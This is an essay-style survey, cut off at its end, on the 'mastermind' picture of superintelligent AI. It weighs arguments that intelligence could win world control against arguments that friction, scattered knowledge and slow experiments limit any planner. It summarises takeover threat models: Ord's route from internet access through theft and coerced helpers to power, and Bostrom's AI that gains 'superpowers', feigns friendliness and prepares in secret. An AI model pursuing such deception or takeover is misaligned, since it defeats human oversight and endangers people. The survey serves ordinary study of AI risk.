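# The "mastermind" picture of superintelligence and what limits a highly intelligent agent

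## What the mastermind picture is and what is in dispute

The mastermind picture is a common way of imagining how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. A single mind, far cleverer than any person, starts with few resources, often little more than an internet connection, and gets its way by planning and manipulation alone. Philosophers, computer scientists and journalists have argued for years over whether anything like this could happen. The argument reached the general news in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided the fears behind such warnings into two kinds, that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon and that people will lose control of it, and the mastermind picture belongs to the second.

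In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis in 2023, the writer Adam Elkus retold a typical version of the mastermind story. A villain with a brilliant mind wants to rule the world but cannot act physically without help. It uses persuasion, bribery and blackmail to build a network of helpers, some of whom don't know whom they serve. By the time governments notice, it holds a threat over them that they cannot counter. It eventually decides that it can never fully trust human promises and kills everyone. Elkus took the story, with some embellishment, from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, who wanted to show how an AI without a body could do harm. Ritchie cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had observed that hackers and scammers already steal, extort and bribe over the internet.

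Ord's account is more careful than the villain story. It comes from *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, and Nautilus published an extract as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Ord calls it a misconception that an AI would need robots to take control, since Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won their power by using words to get millions of people to fight for them. He then sketches a route from internet access, through stolen money and paid or coerced helpers, to the strength of a large criminal organisation. He offers this route as a "lower bound" because people can understand it, and a cleverer agent might know better ones. Human criminals have already taken each of these early steps. The final step, from criminal organisation to control of the world, has much weaker precedents. No conqueror has taken the whole world, and those who took large parts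 of it had physical bodies. For this step Ord lists possibilities, including self-improvement, new weapons and the manipulation of world leaders, but does not work any of them out.

### The basic terms

Definitions of intelligence in this debate mostly concern achieving goals. According to a book chapter published by Manning, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defined it in a 2008 dissertation as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), add that the agent must do so by using information. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting and steering. For example, a commuter predicts that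 the five o'clock train will be full and steers by leaving at four to get a seat.

The dispute only makes sense as a question about how much better thinking would help an agent whose money, allies and tools stay the same. If intelligence just means success at reaching goals, then more intelligence brings more success by definition, and there is nothing to dispute.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it far exceeds people only at arithmetic. A new colleague would qualify if they were much better at law than the best lawyer, at chemistry than the best chemist, at selling than the best salesman, and so on through nearly every kind of thinking.

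Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, not just to work out how. A tenant may know how to repair the boiler but lack the key to the basement. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word for whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money. Bales also distinguishes power over others, which means getting people to do what they otherwise would not, from the power to do a broad range of things oneself. The villain in Elkus's story has almost no power to do anything itself and achieves everything through its power over others, which is why so much of the dispute concerns manipulation.

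Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best that is physically possible. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, gives tic-tac-toe as the classic example of a task with no headroom. An attentive adult never loses, so a superintelligence that follows the rules can do no better. Forks have little headroom either, as Grace guesses that they are already 95% as good as a fork can be. Arithmetic has much more, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads at once. According to *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an article in Arbital's online reference work on AI, a computer can do arithmetic billions of times faster than a person.

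A ceiling is a level of performance at a task that no amount of intelligence can exceed. In tic-tac-toe, the ceiling is perfect play. In calling a fair coin toss, it is being right half the time on average. Someone who calls heads with probability *p* is right with probability *p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½, which is ½ whatever *p* is, so intelligence doesn't help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call mistakes that no amount of intelligence can avoid "irreducible error" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They suspect that this error is high in forecasting political events and in persuading people to act against their own interests, two tasks a mastermind would depend on.

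The tic-tac-toe and coin examples both assume fixed rules. A player who may also distract the opponent, or a caller who may swap the coin, has a different and much larger task, with plenty of room for improvement. This matters because the parties to real conflicts rarely all follow fixed rules.

The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that makes a plan go worse in practice than on paper, especially other people. When friends help you move house, for example, one oversleeps, another has lent out the van, and the sofa does not fit through the door. Elkus complains that in AI doom stories only the humans run into friction.

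A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the pace of the whole process, however fast the other steps become. Suppose a house takes two months to design, four months to get through the permit office and six months to build. An architect who could design it instantly would cut the total from twelve months to ten, but no further improvement in the architect's ability to design would shorten it more.

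### Two senses of "magic"

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote in a 1968 letter to *Science* that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. People who expect great things of superintelligence often appeal to this claim, known as Clarke's third law, and their critics reply that intelligence is not magic. The two sides often use the word "magic" differently.

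Nobody in the dispute claims that a superintelligence could do magic in the sense of breaking the laws of physics. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), which emphasises the limits of intelligence, includes obedience to physical law in its definition of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are far more alarmed, also base their case on what the laws of physics permit.

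Magic can also mean doing something that observers cannot explain, and the bar for that is surprisingly low. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, an online essay, gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who looked at a photograph of nothing but blue sky and correctly said that it came from Indonesia. Most people would have called that impossible, yet a human did it. A video of successes leaves out how often Rainbolt misses, so it is weak evidence that he is reliable. It is better evidence that ordinary people misjudge what information a picture contains.

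If advanced technology looks like magic to people who do not understand it, as Clarke's law holds, then a feat that looks like magic may or may not be possible. Some sceptics also doubt that superior intelligence would look so strange. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that a superintelligence trying to make paperclips would mostly rediscover what factory managers already do, such as buying good equipment, producing at scale, and putting the factory near energy and materials, though it would do these things better and faster.

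### Three questions that people run together

People who disagree about masterminds are often answering different questions. One question is whether minds much better than ours are possible, and the case that they are is fairly strong. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) finds no known reason to think that human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. Brains evolved under tight constraints on energy use and head size, and their parts are slow. A neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles in that time, roughly ten million times as many. Signals in an optical cable travel about a million times faster than signals along a nerve. These figures suggest that there is room to improve on biology, but they do not show that a machine would think ten million times faster, because they compare components, and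 a chip may need a great many cycles to do what a brain does in one step.

Some people dispute even this question, mainly because they don't compare AI with an unaided person. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have the help of AI. They think leaving out that help is a mistake, just as it would be to judge human strength by what people can lift without cranes. Their argument is strongest where the person still contributes something. They concede that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few real-world tasks to turn out like chess.

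Whether better thinking turns into power, how fast, and from what starting point is a separate question. Ord's three conquerors suggest that words can be enough to gain power, but all three had followers with their own reasons to fight, and many ambitious talkers got nowhere and have been forgotten. Grace makes the opposite case by imagining Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over many generations. An AI's power would therefore depend a great deal on how much it can use them. Grace thinks AI systems could probably extract knowledge from the internet better than people do. But they might lack the legal rights, income and trust that let a person use that knowledge, and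 whether they get those is partly up to humans.

Another dispute is whether human imagination is good evidence of what a superintelligence could do. A sceptic may say that nobody has described a convincing way for a bodiless mind to win. A believer may reply that a weak chess player cannot describe how a grandmaster will win either, but can still be confident of losing. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The dispute affects how to treat every scenario in the debate, including Ord's. The weak final step in Ord's route counts against the whole story if imagination is good evidence, but otherwise it may only reflect the limits of the person telling it.

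### If intelligence is not one quantity

Calling some minds "better" or "cleverer" than others seems to assume that minds can be ranked from dull to bright. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is a mistake. Drawing on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, they argue that the possible goals and environments are vast in number and that nobody has a principled way of weighing them against each other. One reasonable scoring system might give an AI a general intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one would give a very different result. Legg, by contrast, held that a single number could in principle summarize intelligence.

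Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others. Even in its strong areas, it would sometimes make errors that few humans would make, as when an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think humans will probably keep some advantages because machines and brains work so differently. An AI that beats people at virtually everything seems less likely to them than one with uneven abilities.

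Bostrom's definition largely survives this objection. It requires an AI to perform far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest. This comparison can be made separately in each domain, so it needs no single scale of intelligence, though someone must decide which domains are "of interest". The objection does undermine talk of a mind "a thousand times smarter" than a human, along with any graph that puts intelligence on one axis. The claim that a lopsided AI is more likely is a forecast, and it leaves open how many strengths humans would keep and whether those would be the ones that matter in a conflict.

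If the forecast is right and no AI ever becomes superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, the question about power narrows to whether an AI could be far enough ahead in the particular skills that bring power. Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of their book's online supplement, points to human groups that exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. But a long secret scheme draws on many different skills, and one blind spot could ruin it. Arbital describes how such a blind spot can appear in a game, where a program may play well enough to shock human masters and still make some moves they can see are wrong.

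Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people may fail to understand what it is doing. They add that a ridiculous mistake is poor evidence that an AI system is weak in general, just as falling for an optical illusion is poor evidence that people are stupid.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that human abilities are so far below the limits set by physics that a superintelligence could beat humanity by means that would look like magic to us. Elkus replies that other people and bad information frustrate every planner, however intelligent, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that on many important tasks there is little room to improve on human performance. Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, doesn't require a mastermind. He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still win if they came to outnumber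 people, gathered more resources and worked together.

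## The case that superior intelligence could do what looks like magic

People who expect a superintelligence to do things that look like magic usually argue that human brains are far from physical limits, that intelligence gave humans their dominance over other animals, and that small advantages in intelligence compound into large ones. They conclude that a machine much more intelligent than people could take control of the world with or without their consent. Bostrom, in the 2016 edition of *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares make the case in two chapters of their book, "Humanity's Special Power" and "We'd Lose". The online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the doubts they try to answer in "We'd Lose", including how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a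 computer.

### How far brains are from the limits

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares try to allow for the many steps that a chip may need to do the work of one neuron. They take a neuron that fires 100 times a second and a transistor, one of the tiny switches in a chip, that switches at least a billion times a second. They then suppose that the machine needs 1,000 switchings, one after another, every time the neuron fires. The machine still comes out ahead by a factor of

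1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

A year lasts about 525,600 minutes, so such a machine would get through a year of human-style thinking in about 53 minutes.

A simple electronic brain could treat every neuron as either firing or silent. Some transistors would record which neurons are firing now, and fixed wiring would determine which ones fire next. This device could run about as fast as its transistors switch, but it would probably be too crude to think, because real neural signals vary in strength and rise and fade at different speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow 1,000 switchings, supposing that a signal's strength changes 1,000 times along its path and that each change depends on the one before. They count only changes that have to happen in sequence, because a chip with enough transistors can do any amount of other work at the same time.

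The estimate covers only the passing of a signal from a neuron that has already fired. It leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no consensus on how many transistors that would take, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switchings in a row. The estimate also leaves out learning, because fixed wiring cannot change with experience. Additional switchings would reduce the speed advantage proportionally. If each firing took 100,000 of them, the advantage would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and at ten million it would disappear. Nobody has built a brain of this kind, and today's AI systems run on general-purpose chips that spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. The estimate is a fairly good argument that physics allows very fast thinking, but it can't be used to predict how fast any particular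 machine will think.

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines whether thinking better, as distinct from thinking faster, would keep improving results above the human level. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns at some point. But the biological limits on human brains, such as head size and energy use, have nothing to do with where that point is, so it would be a coincidence if human intelligence had stopped there.

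Some evidence suggests that the returns to intelligence continue at least to the top of the human range. A long-running American study followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 20% of the lowest quarter and 32% of the highest quarter earned a doctorate, compared with about 1% of the general population. Only 0.4% of the lowest quarter got tenure at a leading American university, while 3% of the highest did. Similarly, 1% of the general population hold a patent, compared with 19% of a group with one-in-10,000 ability. These are correlations, and universities select for the abilities that the study measured. Earning a doctorate or a patent is also quite different from gaining power.

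### What gave humans their dominance

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the argument from human dominance in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk. Five million years ago, the ancestors of lions and wolves hunted with teeth and claws, their prey relied on shells, horns and poison, and no species seemed to be winning. An observer would have thought our soft, unarmed ancestors harmless. They would have needed steel to cut stone, but their bodies could not produce steel or enough heat to melt metal. Their fingers were far too big to pick up a strand of DNA. Their descendants now work steel and edit DNA. Yudkowsky tells this story to answer people who think that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet until someone built it a robot body.

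Yudkowsky rejects the idea that guns, money or charisma matter more than intelligence. He argues that people had to invent guns, that the human species started without money, as an AI would, and that charisma comes from the brain, as skill at chess does. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, including the ability to move a crowd to tears or to aim a rifle.

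This definition is broad enough to cause problems, as Patel (2026) found with a similar one in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

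Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills a successful politician has. But companies currently make AI smarter by training it on tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power. This is a good objection to the idea that the cleverest individual ends up in charge. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the cleverer group does, and Patel doesn't press it against that idea. Having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire, even though Trevithick himself got little out of it.

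### The reply from cumulative culture

A deeper objection is that individual intelligence may not explain human dominance at all. It draws on *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, distinguishes three ways living things learn. Species adapt through their genes over many generations. Individual animals learn during their lives, but most of what they learn dies with them. Humans copy one another so thoroughly that useful discoveries outlive their discoverers and accumulate. On this view, the moon landing was possible mainly because of this accumulated knowledge and budgets that let engineers fail until they had learned enough.

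Even bright people do badly without the right knowledge. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit lived, because they didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes. Europeans used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years, although these have no zero and make arithmetic clumsy, and the better system eventually reached them from outside. Children now learn that system at primary school. People can easily think they could have invented something because they found it easy to learn.

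The same essay goes further and puts the difference in intelligence between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee at "small to none". This is hard to reconcile with its own account of how culture reshaped the human body. Once copying others became essential to survival, evolution favoured larger brains and a longer childhood to learn in, and human infants are now born with an instinct to imitate. That looks like a large difference between human and chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly count it as part of what they call intelligence.

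Readers argued over the same point in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of Bostrom's chapters for an online reading group. One reader said that a human of 20,000 years ago had capabilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet, although the brain has changed little since. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread over the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. The first reader attributed this to stone tools, clothing and fire. But people invented tools and clothing and taught one another to make them, so the exchange suggests that brains and culture were both necessary, though it doesn't show how much each contributed.

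If culture explains much of humans' advantage over other animals, that advantage is a less certain guide to AI. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short online post, suggests that cleverer animals do not generally win, and that humans may instead have crossed a line no other species has. There could be another such line between humans and future AI, but according to the post there is no good reason to be, say, 90% confident of it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a related doubt in a review of Bostrom's book. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable leap in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

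The usual answer to the objection from culture is that AI could have culture too, and could be better at it. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, learns by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with much of the knowledge that took people thousands of years to build up. *Limits to Learning* itself likens this training to human imitation. People have to pass on what they learn by talking, writing and teaching, and each student starts more or less from the beginning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect digital minds to copy themselves and share experiences directly. If one copy learned a new skill, the others could have it without years of schooling.

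This answer is persuasive about existing knowledge, but less so about knowledge that nobody has yet. *Limits to Learning* asks whether you would rather have every research paper of the next fifty years now or an IQ of 200. Many people would take the papers, because they would contain the results of fifty years of experiments. An AI that has read everything still needs new observations to go beyond what is already known, and those may be slow to collect.

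The answer also shifts the argument away from the single mind of the mastermind picture. One reader who disagreed with Patel imagined thousands of nearly identical copies working together, with a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people. That would be a frightening opponent, but it resembles a new civilisation more than a lone genius, and it would need a great many computers from the start.

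### How small advantages compound

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that even a small lead in intelligence can grow very quickly, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors as people who turned modest advantages into dominance. For AI, the most important version of this idea is the mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still.

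In a 2013 paper on Good's idea, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a mind gets from using its improved abilities to improve itself again. A modest difference in this return can determine whether an AI gains a small lead or an overwhelming one. Suppose that an AI raises its ability by 10 points, and that each improvement helps it to find another one half as large. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each improvement instead leads to one 1.2 times as large, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing until something else stops them.

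Nobody knows what the return would be for a real AI, or whether it would stay the same as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky looks to evolution for evidence. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so steps up in intelligence cannot always have required a huge increase in hardware. Sotala takes this as a sign that fairly limited improvements could bring drastic gains. This inference assumes that the extra brain tissue and its better organisation produced the gains. If they came largely from culture, the fourfold increase is weaker evidence of what a cleverer machine could do by itself.

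Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" shows where the compounding could lead. There are six:

- Intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind.
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals in spite of opposition.
- Social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control.
- Hacking, for stealing money and computers.
- Technology research, for creating things such as weapons and surveillance.
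- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

An AI would not need all six superpowers at first, because it could use one to develop others. For example, a program that was very good at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers make an AI that gradually takes over the work of improving itself. It acquires any superpowers it still lacks, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly.

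Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the social manipulation superpower would outdo every diplomat, advertiser and con artist put together. An AI with all six superpowers could obviously win a conflict with humanity, so the dispute is over whether any AI could get that far ahead before people noticed and responded. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, includes the premise that the first superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on earth. The six superpowers are all mental skills, so the AI would have to get the physical means by using those skills in a world full of other people.

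Bostrom also thinks that human-level intelligence would be enough to take over much of the reachable universe, given patience, good internal coordination and no opponents. If so, the extra intelligence is needed mainly to deal with opponents, who can change the rules. One member of the reading group worried about an AI that made trillions of dollars trading shares. Another answered that the world would shut its stock markets permanently before it let a single trader become so dominant. Yudkowsky's remark about money supports this reply. Humans imagined money into existence, and it lasts only while they believe in it, so they could refuse to honour an AI's fortune if they knew who owned it.

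### What better thinking would consist of

Sotala looked at research on human experts to find out what a more intelligent machine would do better. In one example, from the psychologist Gary Klein, a fire crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire was in a basement the lieutenant did not know existed. The lieutenant first attributed the decision to extrasensory perception, but in a later interview it became clear that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. Sotala calls this intuition, an automatic comparison of the situation with what the expert knows of similar ones. An expert has met so many similar situations that they notice a mismatch before they can say why.

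When a situation fits no familiar pattern, experts mentally simulate how it might have arisen and what each possible action would lead to. According to Klein, people's simulations tend to be limited to about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory holds no more. Computer models can already include tens of thousands of variables, although combining different kinds of model in one flexible simulation is much harder.

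Sotala's main evidence for how much this would help comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It scored forecasts of world events from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, while the others scored 0.37. Forecasters would get these scores if they always gave the actual outcome a probability of about 65% and 57%, respectively.

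By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to about 81%, though the questions differed between the two years. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala concludes that a moderate improvement in thinking can produce a good deal of foresight. The results show that people differ in forecasting skill, but not that the gains would continue far beyond the level of the best people.

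Sotala accepts that no one can predict some things well. Small errors in measuring the weather grow until a forecast is useless, and something similar may be true of societies. Heninger and Johnson likewise hold that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill at dealing with the world. Sotala therefore rejects the fictional genius whose plan allows for every possibility. An AI could still adapt to surprises faster than its opponents, just as a chess expert who cannot work out the whole game from the first move still beats a novice. Such an AI is a more believable mastermind, but it needs chances to correct its mistakes. If it worked in secret, it might not get many, since one conspicuous failure could expose it.

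Learning such skills would also take experience, which some critics think an AI could gain only slowly, through contact with the world. Sotala replies that much of this experience is already recorded. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents, and the internet holds a vast record of how people deal with one another. An AI could learn from these records by predicting what happened next and checking whether it was right. Sotala expects physics to require new experiments but thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without them.

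In *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky named several achievements that people find hard to attribute to a single process, including cures for cancer and ageing and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. By Sotala's reasoning, these are very different tasks for an AI, because a proof needs very little from the outside world, whereas someone would have to test the cures on living bodies.

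### Human feats that already look like magic

Another argument for the power of intelligence starts from the most impressive things people have done. The 2025 post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives five examples. Trevor Rainbolt can recognise a country from a photograph of its sky. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after a 20-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows in every building. Magnus Carlsen played ten people at chess while blindfolded. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone. The post suggests that if people can do such things, a superintelligence could do much stranger ones.

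Many readers of the post doubted that intelligence explained these feats. Rainbolt credits deliberate practice, and dozens of people are better at the same geography game. Blindfold chess relies on picturing positions several moves ahead, a skill every strong player has to develop anyway. A camera can record a skyline and a chess program can beat Carlsen, but access to these tools has not made anyone a ruler.

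The appeal to practice is not very reassuring, though, because a machine can practise on huge numbers of examples at once and then pass the skill to its copies. One reader pointed out that AI systems built for the geography game had been far better than Rainbolt for years. Another argued that an AI with all of these abilities would be completely different from a person with one. A sceptic replied that this assumes most of what the post set out to show, since nobody has produced an example of a very clever person who acquired several such abilities.

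Guzmán and Voss matter more to the mastermind picture because their feats involved getting other people to do things, but the readers' explanations also weaken these examples more. Guzmán's brother ran the business, and associates brought suitcases of cash into the prison to bribe the staff. Guzmán had money and loyal followers before the prison sentence began, which a mastermind with few resources would lack. Voss was talking to people who were probably surrounded and had good reason to give up. Persuading armed, frightened people to do what is already in their interest is impressive, but it could happen even if the limits on persuasion were fairly tight.

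One reader offered a better example. Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary, won prison guards over to his cause and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. But he never escaped. The group was planning to assassinate the tsar and did not want a prison break to interfere.

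## The case that the world sets the limits

People who doubt the mastermind picture think that most clever schemes fail, as Nechayev's did. They argue that other people, missing information and slow physical work hold back every planner, and that greater intelligence removes only some of these obstacles. A few of their arguments imply a limit that no intelligence could pass, but most imply only that an AI would need more time or more help.

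### Friction

In The New Atlantis, Elkus uses Vladimir Putin's plan to invade Ukraine in 2022 as an example of friction. Putin planned largely alone and in secret, listening only to a small circle. The plan relied on Russian agents in Ukraine to gather intelligence, recruit collaborators and stir up unrest. But nobody was in a position to contradict Putin, so informants, spies and senior officers each passed on what the next person up wanted to hear. Elkus also blames poor military planning, false beliefs about whether Ukrainians would fight, and bad luck. An AI that could act only through people would depend on their reports in the same way, and it might not find out that they had misled it until it was too late.

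A planner with plenty of information can still fail to change what people do. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American health agencies and universities had enormous combined knowledge and computing power, yet in Elkus's judgement they failed spectacularly to get the public to wear masks. They needed to predict how people would react to a policy as well as which policy was best. One objection is that health officials were not a single mind, but Elkus answers that an AI spread across many systems might also struggle to act as one. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that a mask campaign needs the cooperation of nearly everyone, while a mastermind might need only a few hundred well-placed helpers and could ignore anyone who refused.

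Elkus points out that people also cheat machines all the time, though in takeover stories human folly only ever helps the machine. Uber and Lyft drivers have worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares, and fraudsters fill the internet with fake users and fake clicks, so an AI that studied people through online data would learn many false things. Elkus would prefer a black comedy in which an AI simulates its conquest of the world. Swindlers cheat it, people change their behaviour as soon as it has worked them out, and elderly homeowners block its attempts to acquire property. It decides to start by running a social media company instead, as something easier, and that goes just as badly.

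Elkus accepts that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. Friction doesn't defeat every planner. Putin made friction worse for himself by working in isolation, and a planner who could compare thousands of independent reports would be harder to fool. Governments trying to stop an AI would also have faulty reports and reluctant allies, so the AI would only need to suffer less from friction than they did.

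Friction therefore makes plans slower and riskier, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what a planner can achieve. It is most damaging to plans that need many people and have to stay secret. Suppose a plan needs twenty helpers, each with a 95% chance of doing the job without giving the plan away. If those chances are independent, the plan succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski made a similar case with animals in his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He argued that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. An AI without a body would likewise have to get what it wanted by talking. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus, but the birds scattered and survived.

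But people get cats into carriers, usually with food, a towel or help from another person. In Australia, hunters working for bounties killed tens of thousands of emus after the soldiers had given up. Humans now largely control the conditions in which cats and emus live. The examples show that a particular method can fail against a much less intelligent opponent, but not that every method will.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

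The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, knows which vessels will sail half empty this week, but that knowledge will be worthless next week. Many skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into words. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that organisations rely on a great deal of unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

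Readers argued about this below an earlier article on Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. One asked what would stop an AI from persuading people to tell it what they know. A reply defended the article on the grounds that an AI couldn't do this much faster than a person. If a company's staff kept getting oddly specific questions from a stranger, the company would probably notice and tell them not to answer. The reader was not convinced, because large organisations have a poor record of resisting phishing, in which fraudsters pose as someone trustworthy.

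If a company uses an AI for everyday work, employees will explain their jobs to it without any persuasion. Millions of such conversations could give one system more local knowledge than any human planner has ever had, but it would still have trouble with skills that people cannot describe and facts that soon go out of date.

Hayek's own solution to the problem also limits what the argument proves about masterminds. He thought prices pass on scattered knowledge in a usable form. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. A planner who abolished markets would lose this information, but an AI with money could use prices like any other buyer. Hayek may have found a lasting limit on running a whole economy from one place, but the argument is much weaker against a scheme inside an existing economy.

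Some knowledge does not exist yet, so an AI cannot get it by reading. In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can supply it. Kelly's example was ageing, which nobody can work out without experiments on living cells, and those experiments take time.

Lee's readers discussed the same issue using rockets as an example. A million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers could, but someone would still have to build and test it. Every simulation leaves something out, and a supplier might deliver a part that doesn't match its description. One reader replied on Understanding AI that engineers design skyscrapers using good theory and the records of past tests, rather than by watching prototypes fall down, and that an AI could do the same. This is a fair answer for buildings but less convincing for living cells,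 whose behaviour is much harder to simulate. Even for cells, Kelly's argument implies a delay rather than a permanent limit, because the knowledge is available once someone has done the experiment.

Lee makes a stronger claim in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life. Yet when they explain why AI is hard to control, they say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the details of what evolution produced, such as the peacock's tail. Lee concludes that living things, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to understand or control fully. That would limit even a superintelligence, but the peacock example doesn't show it to be true. Predicting what evolution will produce is a different task from designing something,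 because a designer can choose parts that behave predictably.

### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may come to outperform people in many fields and that some AIs may have long-term goals, but they doubt that such an AI could defeat people who have AI of their own. Their argument starts by distinguishing short-term tasks, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from long-term tasks, such as leading a company for ten years or taking over the world. Others can judge the result of a short-term task on its merits straight away, but a long-term task needs a strategy, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until they have tried it.

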